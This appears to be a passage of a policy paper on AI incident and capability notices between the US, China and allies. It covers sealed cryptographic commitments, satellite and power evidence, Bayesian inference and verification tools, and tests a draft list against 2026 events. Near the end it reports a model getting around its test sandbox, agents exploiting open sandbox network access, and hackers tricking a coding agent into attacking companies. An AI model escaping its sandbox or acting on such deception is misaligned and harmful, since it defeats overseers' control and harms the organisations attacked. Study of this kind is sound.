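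Notices could support or undermine such deterrence. A state that fears a secret bid for dominance might mistake an ordinary run for something larger and attack the site, and a notice could correct the mistake. But a notice that identified a run as exceptionally large could provoke an attack. Naming the region reveals little if the rival could find the project without help, but otherwise the notice would give the rival a target. Leaving out the exact site preserves most of the reassurance in either case.

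Alphabet and Alibaba are publicly traded, and news that one of them had reached a new capability level, or abandoned a large run, could affect its share price. Officials on both sides would learn this from the notices before investors did, so each government would need to limit who reads them and forbid those people to trade on the information.

The fourth danger is a bluff. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up the race, but the Americans built faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. A government could announce an AI run that did not exist, or exaggerate a capability. It could even do so in good faith. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some developers' warnings about dangerous models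 might be "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt" that serves the companies' need to attract investment.

Supporters of notices can reply that much of this information is already public, as it was with the Mythos and Astra findings. This argument is strong for announced models but weak for secret runs.

Silence can also do harm, because officials who know little about a rival may plan for the worst. Einstein wrote after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But silence does not always cause alarm. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how far it had got. Notices are therefore most useful as reassurance about events that a rival can partly see, such as a large data centre starting up. A notice about a hidden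 capability finding may create the alarm it is supposed to prevent.

### Ways to say less

The simplest way to reveal less is to replace exact figures with wide bands. If the notice in the earlier example had given a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, an analyst who knew that the company had 100,000 chips could have estimated only that the run would last between 29 and 293 days. The drawback is that the recipient cannot tell a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP from one of 9 × 10²⁶, or check the claim closely. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers acceptable ambiguity may look like deception to the other. The agreement should therefore fix the bands in advance, so that neither side can choose how vague its notices are.

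A government could protect a training run from sabotage by sending the notice after training ends. But by then the recipient may already have noticed the activity and drawn its own conclusions. A long delay also makes secret racing worthwhile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development in which the follower starts six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly worked at the leader's normal speed while the leader paused, it would catch up in about six months, and a notice delayed that long would arrive too late to matter.

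Yearly totals hide individual projects. A government might report that its companies had carried out nine notifiable runs, four of them in the highest band. This would show whether activity was growing, but not why a particular data centre had started drawing power in March. But totals hide little when there are few events. If a country had only one notifiable run, its yearly compute total would be that run's exact compute.

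A neutral third party could receive the full details and tell the other government only whether the notice was accurate. This could avoid the conflict between openness and security, but only if both sides believe that the third party is impartial and can keep secrets. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM, the United Nations body that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes. An evaluator such as METR might satisfy Washington, but Beijing would have reason to doubt an American organisation. The recipient would also be unable to check the verdict for itself.

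A **cryptographic commitment** lets a government fix the contents of a notice now and reveal them later. It works like a sealed envelope that the sender cannot alter after handing it over:

1. The sender writes the full notice in an agreed format, with the exact compute, start date and site.
2. It adds a long random number, which it keeps secret.
3. It puts both through a hash function such as SHA-256, a public procedure that turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one digit gives a completely different one.
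4. It sends the string to the other government, which records the date. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the notice.
5. On an agreed date, perhaps a year later, the sender reveals the notice and the random number.
6. The recipient puts them through the same function. If the result matches the string it received, the sender has not changed the notice.

The random number is essential because a notice has few plausible versions. With 365 possible start dates, 100 compute figures and 50 sites, there are only 1,825,000 combinations, and an ordinary computer could try them all within seconds if there were no random number. The sender can also seal the fields separately, each with its own random number, and later reveal the compute figure without revealing the site.

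A commitment gives almost no reassurance on the day it is sent, because the recipient learns only that something has been sealed. It also does not prove that the notice is true. A government can seal a lie, refuse to open the commitment, or seal several versions and later reveal the most convenient one. The agreement should therefore allow only one commitment for each notice, or one for each field if the sender seals them separately. It should also specify in advance which commitments the sender must open, and treat a refusal as a violation. Once a commitment is opened, the recipient can compare the details with what it has learned in the meantime, which gives the sender a reason to be accurate from the start.

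Used together, a band and a commitment make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The recipient gets a rough answer at once and can later check whether it was honest. For the run in the example, the notice could leave out the site altogether and read:

> Reference: 7F3K. A private company in the United States will begin training a general-purpose model in March 2027. The largest single run will use between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The attached 64-character string seals the exact compute and start date. We will reveal both by 1 March 2028, along with the random number used to generate the string.

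## Checking notices against outside evidence

A government that opens a sealed notice a year later can compare it only with what it has found out for itself. An outside signature is evidence of AI development that another state can gather without the developer's help, such as satellite images or power use. Most signatures reveal where computing capacity is and roughly how much there is, but few reveal what the chips are doing, which most notices would be about.

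### Images and electricity

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres, which gives a good idea of what a foreign analyst could learn from above. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually hear of a site from news reports or company announcements. They then check satellite images for three things that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

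IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers with two large fans each, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch's model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for the building's size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

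Colossus 2 in Memphis is one of the best documented sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing to February 2025, the first 239 MW of IT power to October, 490 MW to April 2026 and 946 MW to June. A foreign government would therefore have had almost eight months' warning before any chips ran there. But the 946 MW figure is based partly on the company's own data. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing gives the server power of each phase, for a total of about 830 MW. Epoch then adds its usual 14% for other equipment. The images are broadly consistent with this figure, since Epoch calculates that the visible cooling could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW.

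Without the filing, an analyst with Epoch's typical error could only have estimated the site's capacity as between about 680 and 1,320 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 second in November, at about 1,037 MW, behind Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle. With errors of that size, the two sites could easily be in the reverse order.

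There are also gaps between public images. After Colossus 2 began operating, Epoch's dated observations were up to 86 days apart, so a month-long training run could have started and finished between two of them. Intelligence agencies with their own satellites can take images more often, but a data centre's roof changes little from week to week.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are better for tracking construction than activity. Its main case is a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The announcement was therefore premature, unless Khazna meant something else by "steel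 structures". The same method could show that a large new site announced by a government did not yet exist.

Thermal images from drones help Epoch tell when a site has started operating. But a government can't easily fly drones over a rival's territory, and the images show only that the equipment is on.

Grid connections often become public before a site opens. In May 2025 the Memphis utility said xAI's first Colossus site was receiving 150 MW and that it expected the site to receive another 150 MW that autumn. Such figures are fairly reliable, but they show only the size of the connection. Hourly consumption records would reveal more, but normally only the utility and its customer have them. Some sites also generate their own power. In April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15. The company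 began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

All this evidence is easier to find in the United States, where many local governments post permits online. Most of the sites in Epoch's database are American, and Epoch estimates that the database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%.

### Chips, companies and people

Chip shipments show how much computing power a country is acquiring. Epoch AI's explorer for AI chip imports, introduced in October 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch's data-centre estimates assume that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale, so a surge in imports can give some warning of new capacity. But a national total does not show which site receives the chips or what the site is for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China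 Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like banks' customer checks.

Analysts need to know the type of chip as well as the number. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent, compared with 0.85 kW at Colossus 2. An analyst who saw 170 MW and assumed that Huawei used the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate the site's computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

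Company filings are among the more trustworthy documents, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. SpaceX's filing gave chip counts that satellite images could not have shown. However, filings usually come out weeks or months after the events they describe, and they seldom mention a particular training run. A state laboratory or private company may not publish any.

A public model is the best evidence that a capability exists, since foreign officials can test it themselves. However, they must wait until its release, and they can estimate training compute only roughly from test scores. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that tests of public products miss models that a developer uses only internally. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers and give them different answers.

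Job movements are much weaker evidence. Advertisements for technicians may reveal a new site, and researchers who suddenly stop publishing may have joined a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that the work had become secret. But researchers change jobs and stop publishing for many ordinary reasons, and AI companies already leave much of their work unpublished.

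Capability findings and internal deployment leave almost no trace outside a company, but people inside can know about them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the technical report for GPT-4, 529 in the one for Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one for Gemini. Any of them could in principle become a whistleblower or an intelligence source, although the number of people who know may fall as AI systems take over more of the research. Evidence from insiders could arrive within days or never. It is also hard to use openly, because a government that reveals it may expose its source.

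### Chips, days and megawatts

The hardware formula for training compute gives a rough idea of which runs a foreign government could connect with a visible site. Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Together, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days.

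The first Colossus site is a convenient guide to power per chip. The Federation of American Scientists puts it at 200,000 chips and about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 15 MW |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 45 MW |
| 67,000 | 43 days | 100 MW |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 150 MW |
| 300,000 | 10 days | 450 MW |

Epoch finds sites below about 100 MW harder to discover. On these assumptions, a site becomes conspicuous at about 67,000 chips. A site with 10,000 chips would not stand out, because it would use about 15 MW, as many ordinary data centres and factories do. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP there would take almost ten months, and competitors would probably have released something better by then. Commercial pressure therefore pushes the largest runs towards visible sites.

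Newer chips weaken that connection. Colossus 2 can perform about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second at 8-bit precision using 946 MW. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days would need only about 43 MW, well below the level at which a site becomes easy to find. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would need 430 MW. Governments that raise their training threshold as models grow therefore also keep notifiable runs easier to detect. A state determined to conceal a run could still weaken most of these signs, but doing so would take time and money, and more people would know about the run.

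### Training a model or serving its users

An observer can't tell from seeing a site whether a company is training a model or serving its users, because the same chips do both. Epoch's power capacity figures don't resolve this, since they measure how much power a site could draw rather than how much it is drawing, and operators can divide a site among many jobs. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, so even an observer who knew its exact power use would have to work out how much each company used and for what purpose.

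A very large site can also complete a notifiable run quickly. At 40% utilisation, all of Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 32 hours. It could do this over a weekend and then return to serving customers, with no change to its buildings, cooling equipment or substations.

Detailed power measurements might help. Baker and colleagues discuss "workload classification", which uses measurements such as power draw to tell development from deployment, but they consider the results too coarse to verify detailed rules. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction even harder because much of its computation consists of a model generating answers, as it does for customers.

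Outside evidence is better at setting an upper limit on how much computation a site could have done. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, Huawei's Horinger site would need about 180 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. If China announced that it had completed a run of that size there in three months, the claim would be false unless the estimate of the site was badly wrong or other sites had taken part. American analysts could therefore catch some bluffs even though they could not tell what Horinger was computing.

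The table matches the outside evidence to the events a government might announce.

| Event | Best outside evidence | What it can confirm | What it can contradict | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large computing cluster | Images, permits, grid connections; months ahead | Place, approximate size and opening date | Silence about a large site, or a site that does not exist | Exact chips and their use |
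| Training run | Site capacity; weeks or months late | That the developer could have carried it out | A run too large for the available sites | Start date, exact compute and purpose |
| Capability finding | Tests of a released model; insiders | The ability, once others can test the model | A claim that a released model lacks an ability | Findings about unreleased models, and their dates |
| Limited release | Selected customers and the press; usually within days | That outsiders have access | A denial, if a customer talks | The full list of customers |
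| General release or open weights | The public model; same day | The release and the date | A missing or late notice | What the developer knew beforehand |
| Internal deployment | Insiders and intelligence; late or never | Very little | A denial, if a source is reliable | Almost everything |
| Incident | The victim's logs; hours to months | Damage and technical traces | A denial, if the traces lead to the developer | Cause, intent and instructions |

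The events that most need a notice are often the hardest to check. When a notice reports internal deployment or a capability finding, the recipient has to rely mostly on the sender's account. Incidents are easier to check because the victim has its own evidence, though it may need the developer's logs to find out why the attack happened.

### What a missing notice is worth

A government that sends no notice may have had nothing to report, or it may have chosen not to report an event. An official can use Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives, to work out how much to conclude from the lack of a notice.

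Suppose that companies in the other country carry out a notifiable training run in half of all quarters, and that their government announces 90% of these runs. In 2,000 such quarters, there would be 1,000 with a run, 900 of them announced and 100 not, and 1,000 without a run. A quarter with no notice is therefore one of 1,100, of which 100 hide a run. The chance of a hidden run is 100 ÷ 1,100, or 9%. In general, it is

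r × (1 − h) ÷ [r × (1 − h) + (1 − r)],

where r is the share of quarters with a run and h is the share of runs that the government announces. If the government never announced anything, h would be zero and the chance would stay at 50%. A missing notice is informative only when notices normally arrive.

Suppose outside evidence reveals 45% of unannounced runs and wrongly suggests a run in 5% of the quarters without one. The 45% is Epoch's estimate of its global coverage, used here as an illustration because nobody has measured a detection rate for secret training runs. Analysts would detect 45 of the 100 hidden runs and raise 50 false alarms in the 1,000 empty quarters. The chance that an alarm is correct would be 45 ÷ 95, or 47%.

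| Evidence | Chance of a hidden run if the government announces 90% of runs | Chance if it announces 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 9% | 33% |
| No notice and no sign from outside | 5% | 22% |
| No notice and a sign from outside | 47% | 82% |

Finding no sign of a run lowers suspicion only slightly, because the analysts miss more than half of the runs. Finding a sign of a run without a matching notice raises suspicion sharply, but if the government usually reports its runs, the alarm is still slightly more likely to be false than true. The sensible response would be to ask the other government, so an agreement should include a right to ask about a particular site and a deadline for the answer.

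The false-alarm rate of 5% is probably too low, because outsiders struggle to tell training from serving customers. At 30%, there would be 300 false alarms, and the chance of a hidden run after an alarm would be 45 ÷ 345, or 13%, barely above the 9% that follows from silence alone. Better images would not help much, because the analyst needs evidence about what the chips are doing.

Repeated violations are easier to catch. If each hidden run had an independent 45% chance of detection, four runs would all escape only about 9% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, since analysts who have never found a site will miss every run there.

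### Announcing the computing cluster instead

Governments could avoid some of these problems by announcing the hardware. Commissioning a large cluster (a group of linked chips that can work on one computation) is the easiest AI event to see. Construction takes months and leaves a record in permits and grid plans, and both sides can estimate the cluster's size.

The United States briefly had a domestic rule of this kind. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, the rule covered clusters in a single data centre with network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. The 100,000 chips in the example above have exactly this capacity and need 29 days to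 reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

The order's threshold would have become outdated quickly. Epoch AI reports that in September 2024 the largest site had the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips, or about 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 8-bit precision. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since that summer, and Colossus 2 now has about 22 times the threshold capacity.

A low cluster threshold would make notices between governments less one-sided than the training thresholds in use. At a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the United States would send nearly all the notices. China would have at least one cluster to announce at a threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second, since Horinger's estimated capacity is about 1.6 × 10²⁰.

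The opening date needs a definition, because large sites open in stages. Colossus 2 reached the capacity of 278,000 H100 chips in October 2025, 556,000 in April 2026 and 1,112,000 in June. A rule that required a new notice after each doubling would have produced three. The trigger could read:

> A government must give notice at least 30 days before a computing cluster on its territory first exceeds 10²⁰ operations a second at 8-bit precision, and again before each doubling of its capacity. The notice must include the region, owner, approximate capacity, and whether the owner expects to use the cluster mainly for training or for serving users. The two governments will review the threshold every year.

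The state hosting the cluster would send the notice, even if a foreign company owned the cluster, just as the host state does for a military exercise. The rule would do the sender little harm, since a rival would probably see the site anyway.

Of the possible notices, a cluster notice would reveal the least about capability. A new cluster may train a frontier model, run an existing one for millions of users, or stand partly idle while its operator waits for customers. A cluster notice would not have revealed GPT-5's improvement on GPT-4.5, for example. Cluster notices are best used to support notices of training runs. If a government declares its large clusters, the recipient can add up their capacity and check whether the announced runs would fit within it.

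### What cooperative checks would add

A state can learn much more if the other side cooperates. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI: security features on the chips, taps on the network between them, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements, because a state could evade them.

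Chip-based records would address the main weakness of outside evidence. A chip with suitable security features could keep a trustworthy log of the programs it ran, and the company could prove the log was genuine without handing over its model. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features, which protect data during a computation and let others check which program is running. But the recipient would have to trust the chip's design and manufacture, and either government might suspect a hidden flaw.

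Sampled re-computation would check whether a declared training run took place as described. It could work as follows:

1. The developer saves the model's weights at regular points during training, along with the data and code for each segment between them.
2. It gives the verifier a cryptographic commitment to these records.
3. After the run, the verifier chooses some segments at random.
4. A secure data centre that both sides trust repeats those segments and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.
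5. Power meters at the original site provide an estimate of the total computing done there, which should match the declared work.

If a share q of the segments is false and the verifier tests n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 5% of the segments are false, 60 tests would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided that a test always detects a false segment. That condition is hard to meet, because repeated AI computations can differ slightly for innocent reasons and a dishonest developer might design data to pass the test. Re-computation covers only the work that a developer declares, so the verifier also needs the power readings to look for undeclared work.

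Inspectors could compare a site with its declaration, count racks and install cameras. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how far the nuclear agency's methods could be used for AI. An inspection can confirm that a building contains what its owner declared, but it can show what the chips computed last month only if the site kept reliable records. Harack, Trager and colleagues (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025) advise governments to keep AI facilities apart from sensitive military equipment, so that they can later admit inspectors without exposing other secrets.

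| Check | What it would add to a notice | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-based records | Which programs ran, and for how long | Some features exist; new ones would take years to design and spread |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Power sensors and re-computation | Whether declared runs are genuine and account for the site's activity | Could suit existing chips, but several technical problems remain |
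| Inspections | Whether a site matches its declaration | Well tested in nuclear safeguards, not yet in AI |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Unreported runs, findings and internal use | Could start soon; reliability is uncertain |

Both groups think verification will become feasible with enough work, though not immediately. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design and deploy. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the practical work. They point out that precise checks might need a sensor or tap for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean building and installing millions of devices. Fewer would be enough if governments accepted larger errors.

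Notification can tolerate larger errors than a limit on AI development can. Under a limit, a small amount of hidden computing could be a serious violation. A notice that places a run between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP is already imprecise by a factor of ten, so a few power meters in each building might be enough to check it. Meters would not help check a capability finding, which depends on test results, not the amount of computation.

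Whistleblower programmes could cover some of those findings. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of their employer's declarations in confidence, arranging regular meetings with verifiers, and paying rewards for accurate reports. Between rival states, employees would need explicit legal protection, since anyone who told a foreign government about an unreleased model could otherwise be prosecuted for espionage. It would be safer for employees to report to their own government, but the other state would then have to trust that government to pass the reports on.

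*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many methods for verifying international agreements also suit domestic regulation. The American and Chinese governments could therefore each start by testing power meters and sampled re-computation on their own companies, then compare error rates before negotiating any access to each other's data centres.

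## A draft list tested on the events of 2026

This section combines the triggers for each kind of event into one list and applies it to the events of January to November 2026. It assumes that the United States, China, Australia and the European countries concerned had all agreed to the list beforehand.

### The draft list

> Each party shall notify the others of the events below by the deadline shown. It shall send incident notices only to the parties concerned. Within 30 days of joining, it shall declare the capability levels its developers have already reached and the clusters on its territory that already exceed the threshold.

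| Event | Threshold | Deadline | Fields | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer begins or resumes training | Expected total compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above a tenth of the largest declared run if that is higher | 30 days before | Month, country, private or state developer, compute band; exact figures sealed | Delays of up to 30 days need no correction |
| A computing cluster opens or grows | 10²⁰ operations a second at 8-bit precision, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 times that figure, and so on | 30 days before | Region, owner, approximate capacity, main use | As above |
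| A developer concludes that a model has reached a listed level, or cannot rule it out | Helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons; helps create novel ones; or exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | 48 hours after | Area, level, date, degree of certainty | Later models from the same developer at the same level; automation of AI research |
| Selected customers first use a model that the public cannot | Model above the training threshold or at a listed level | Day of release | Date, type of customer, planned general release | Outside testers; intelligence services; general releases |
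| A developer publishes weights | At least two-thirds of the best published weights' score on a listed danger test | 14 days before | Planned date, test results without safeguards | Delays of up to 14 days |
| A developer uses a new model internally | 5,000 agent-hours in a week, for models above the training threshold or at a listed level | 14 days after | Date, any listed level | Later versions without a new level |
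| A model causes an incident | Uninstructed break-in, severe harm, stolen weights or loss of control, if it may affect another party, look like an attack there, or spread | 48 hours after the developer has a reasonable belief | Dates, systems affected, technical traces, whether the model is still active | Crimes planned by people, unless the harm is severe; state operations |

The training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already appears in American and Chinese rules. Fixed steps for clusters let both sides know in advance which expansion will need the next notice. A capability notice is due at the first serious doubt, because waiting for certainty would have given no warning before GPT-6 Astra's rollout. Limited releases are on the list because foreign officials cannot test those models themselves. Published weights need advance notice because nobody can recall them. Notice of internal use comes afterwards,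 since companies rarely know when they will pass the threshold. The incident deadline runs from reasonable belief, a test that an honest developer can meet. Research automation stays in quarterly reports because companies measure it in different ways.

### Eleven months of events

Few models have public scores on a common test of dangerous capabilities, so the calendar uses size as a stand-in. It counts open-weight models with at least 700 billion parameters, excluding previews. Numbers in brackets are days of the month. The last column gives the notices due for each month's events, although some would have gone out earlier or later.

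| Month | General releases (no notice) | Events that need a notice | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Qwen3-Max-Thinking (26) | Weights: Kimi K2.5 (27) | 1 |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (5) | Weights: GLM-5 (12). Cluster: Meta's Prometheus (27) | 2 |
| March | GPT-5.4 (5) | None | 0 |
| April | Muse Spark (8), GPT-5.5 (23) | Weights: GLM-5.1 (7), Kimi K2.6 (20), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro (27). Limited release: Claude Mythos Preview (7). Finding: the same model's hacking ability. Incidents: Anthropic's models at three organisations. Cluster: Colossus 2 | 9 |
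| May | Qwen3.7-Max (20), Claude Opus 4.8 (28) | Incident: German website | 1 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 (9) | Weights: GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code (16), Meituan's LongCat-2.0 (30). Limited release: Claude Mythos 5 (9). Incident: Australian Medicare portal (18). Cluster: Colossus 2 again | 6 |
| July | GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 (9), Claude Opus 5 (24) | Weights: Thinking Machines' Inkling (15), Kimi K3 (27). Incident: Hugging Face (11) | 3 |
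| August | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13) | Weights: Qwen3.8 (12), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (13), GLM-5.3 (late August). Finding: GPT-6 Astra (6) | 4 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (1), Claude Opus 5.5 (22) | Weights: MiMo-V2.6-Pro (22). Limited releases: Claude Mythos 5.1 (1), GPT-6 Astra (3), Gemini 4 Argon (30) | 4 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon (13) | Weights: Kimi K3.1 Pro (23), Mistral Large 4 (29). Limited release: Gemini 4 Carbon (28) | 3 |
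| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (9), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17), Gemini 4 Neon (19) | Limited release: Claude Mythos 5.2 (9) | 1 |

The draft list would have produced 34 notices, or about three a month. Sixteen concern open weights, seven limited releases, six incidents, three clusters and two capability findings. The United States would have sent 19, China 14 and France one. A small office could handle that number, but the notices would have arrived unevenly, with none in March and many in April.

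Some of the table's entries are uncertain. The first of Anthropic's three incidents began in April, but the second and third may have happened later. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when it announced Mythos Preview, so that finding is arguable. The date for Kimi K3.1 Pro is its launch date, and the weights may have followed. The count of limited releases is correct only if all seven models were above the training threshold or at a listed level. Prometheus may have passed its step before 27 February, when Epoch AI recorded it as the largest site by computing power.

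**The counts for training runs and internal use are guesses.** Neither appears in the table, because companies publish almost no dates for them. Three known models released in 2025 exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 16 such models in the first eleven months of 2026, so the draft would have produced three to 16 training notices. Any model that large has probably also passed 5,000 agent-hours of internal use before release, which would add three to 16 more notices. Including the events in the table, the full draft would have produced between 40 and 66 notices.

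It is unclear whether a training notice was due even for GPT-6 Astra, the best-known model of the year. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, puts its training compute at about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the threshold for a notice. With an error of 30% in either direction, the true figure could be above or below it.

### Late, missing and redundant notices

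If each company had told its government only when it told the public, ten of the 34 notices would have been on time: the seven limited releases, the Astra finding, the Hugging Face incident and Mistral's weights. Four would have been late or probably late: the Medicare and German incidents, and the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Moonshot and Z.ai announced only 11 and 14 days before release. That is too late if a government needs a week to pass the news on. The other 20 are impossible to judge, mostly because nobody outside the company knows when it set a release date or discovered a problem.

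Even if everyone had met the deadlines, recipients would have learned almost nothing new from 11 of the 34 notices. Developers announced all seven limited releases on the day of release. OpenAI published the Astra finding and its role in the Hugging Face attack before a notice was due abroad. Mistral had already announced its weights, and a notice about GLM-5.3 could have arrived as late as the day of Z.ai's announcement. The Kimi K3 notice would have been much more useful because other governments would have received it by 13 July, three days before Moonshot launched the model.

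Cluster notices would have been more informative than they look, because outsiders are poor at predicting opening dates. Epoch AI's *introducing the frontier data centers hub* forecast in November 2025 that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026 and Prometheus in May. Colossus 2 had only 490 MW of IT power in April and 946 MW in June, so it was probably two to four months late. Prometheus still had only 676 MW in November. Epoch's current figures for Colossus 2 also differ. *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* (2026) puts it at about 946 MW in early November, but Epoch's *data centers* page puts it at 1,246 MW. A notice would help a reader abroad tell whether the site grew or Epoch revised its estimate, which they cannot do from these figures.

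On these estimates, at least two more cluster notices would have been due, on unknown dates. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had capacity equivalent to 370,000 H100 chips in October 2025. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which uses Epoch's data, puts it at 769,000 a year later, so it must have passed the step at about 404,000. New Carlisle had grown to 818,000, just above the next step at about 808,000. Given the usual error in such estimates, it may not have crossed that step yet.

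The draft would have missed several events altogether:

- The fifth-largest site on Kiplinger's list is in Johor, Malaysia, with the capacity of 584,000 H100 chips. Malaysia is not a party, and under the draft only the host state has to give notice.
- In August, Kimi K3 got around the sandbox in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The draft puts the duty on the developer, but here the British testers knew first and Moonshot may have known nothing.
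- Also in August, hackers persuaded the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation and used it to attack seven companies, as Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) recounts. People planned the attack, so the draft covers it only if the harm was severe.
- In November, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its High level for AI self-improvement. The draft leaves this subject to quarterly reports.

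The first two gaps are easy to narrow. The draft could require a company's home government to announce clusters the company rents or owns abroad, and let whichever government discovers an incident notify the developer's home state.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a harder case. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as calling it the first model at this level that the company is "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an earlier internal model had reached the level. If the draft had listed reaching that level as a notifiable event, a notice might have been due well before November, and no outsider could have known.

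The calendar also depends on what companies choose to reveal. Anthropic had offered Fable 5.2 to selected partners for some time before its general release, according to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report. That limited release has no known start date.

The calendar contains no incidents caused by a Chinese developer's own use or testing of its models. Colville looked for such incidents in the developers' technical papers for *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their sandboxes had left open and sometimes crashed internal systems. None reports an agent that escaped a properly secured sandbox or harmed an outside organisation. Such incidents may not have happened, or companies may have reported them only to the authorities, since Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the government but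 not to the public.

### Three packages on the same calendar

Governments may want to start with less than the full list. The table compares three smaller packages with the full draft, first for all parties and then for an agreement between the United States and China alone. It assumes that none of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered was Chinese.

| Package | Notices, all parties | Notices, US and China only | Sent by the US | Sent by China |
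|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Incidents, open weights and capability findings | 24 | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| The same with training runs | 27–40 | 21–34 | 7–20 | 14 |
| Full draft | 40–66 | 34–60 | 20–46 | 14 |

The **incidents-only** package is closest to what the two governments agreed in September and to the uses that the experts in VOA's report expect. It also resembles a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee. According to the Indian news agency IANS, she called in October for a secure channel to Beijing for AI malfunctions, losses of control and other serious incidents that threaten either country's security.

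This package would have produced one notice between Washington and Beijing in eleven months, about the Hugging Face attack. Cantwell's wording might have produced none, because it is doubtful that the attack threatened China's security. Her framework would separately have the United States share information with allies about serious incidents, which could have covered the Australian and German cases.

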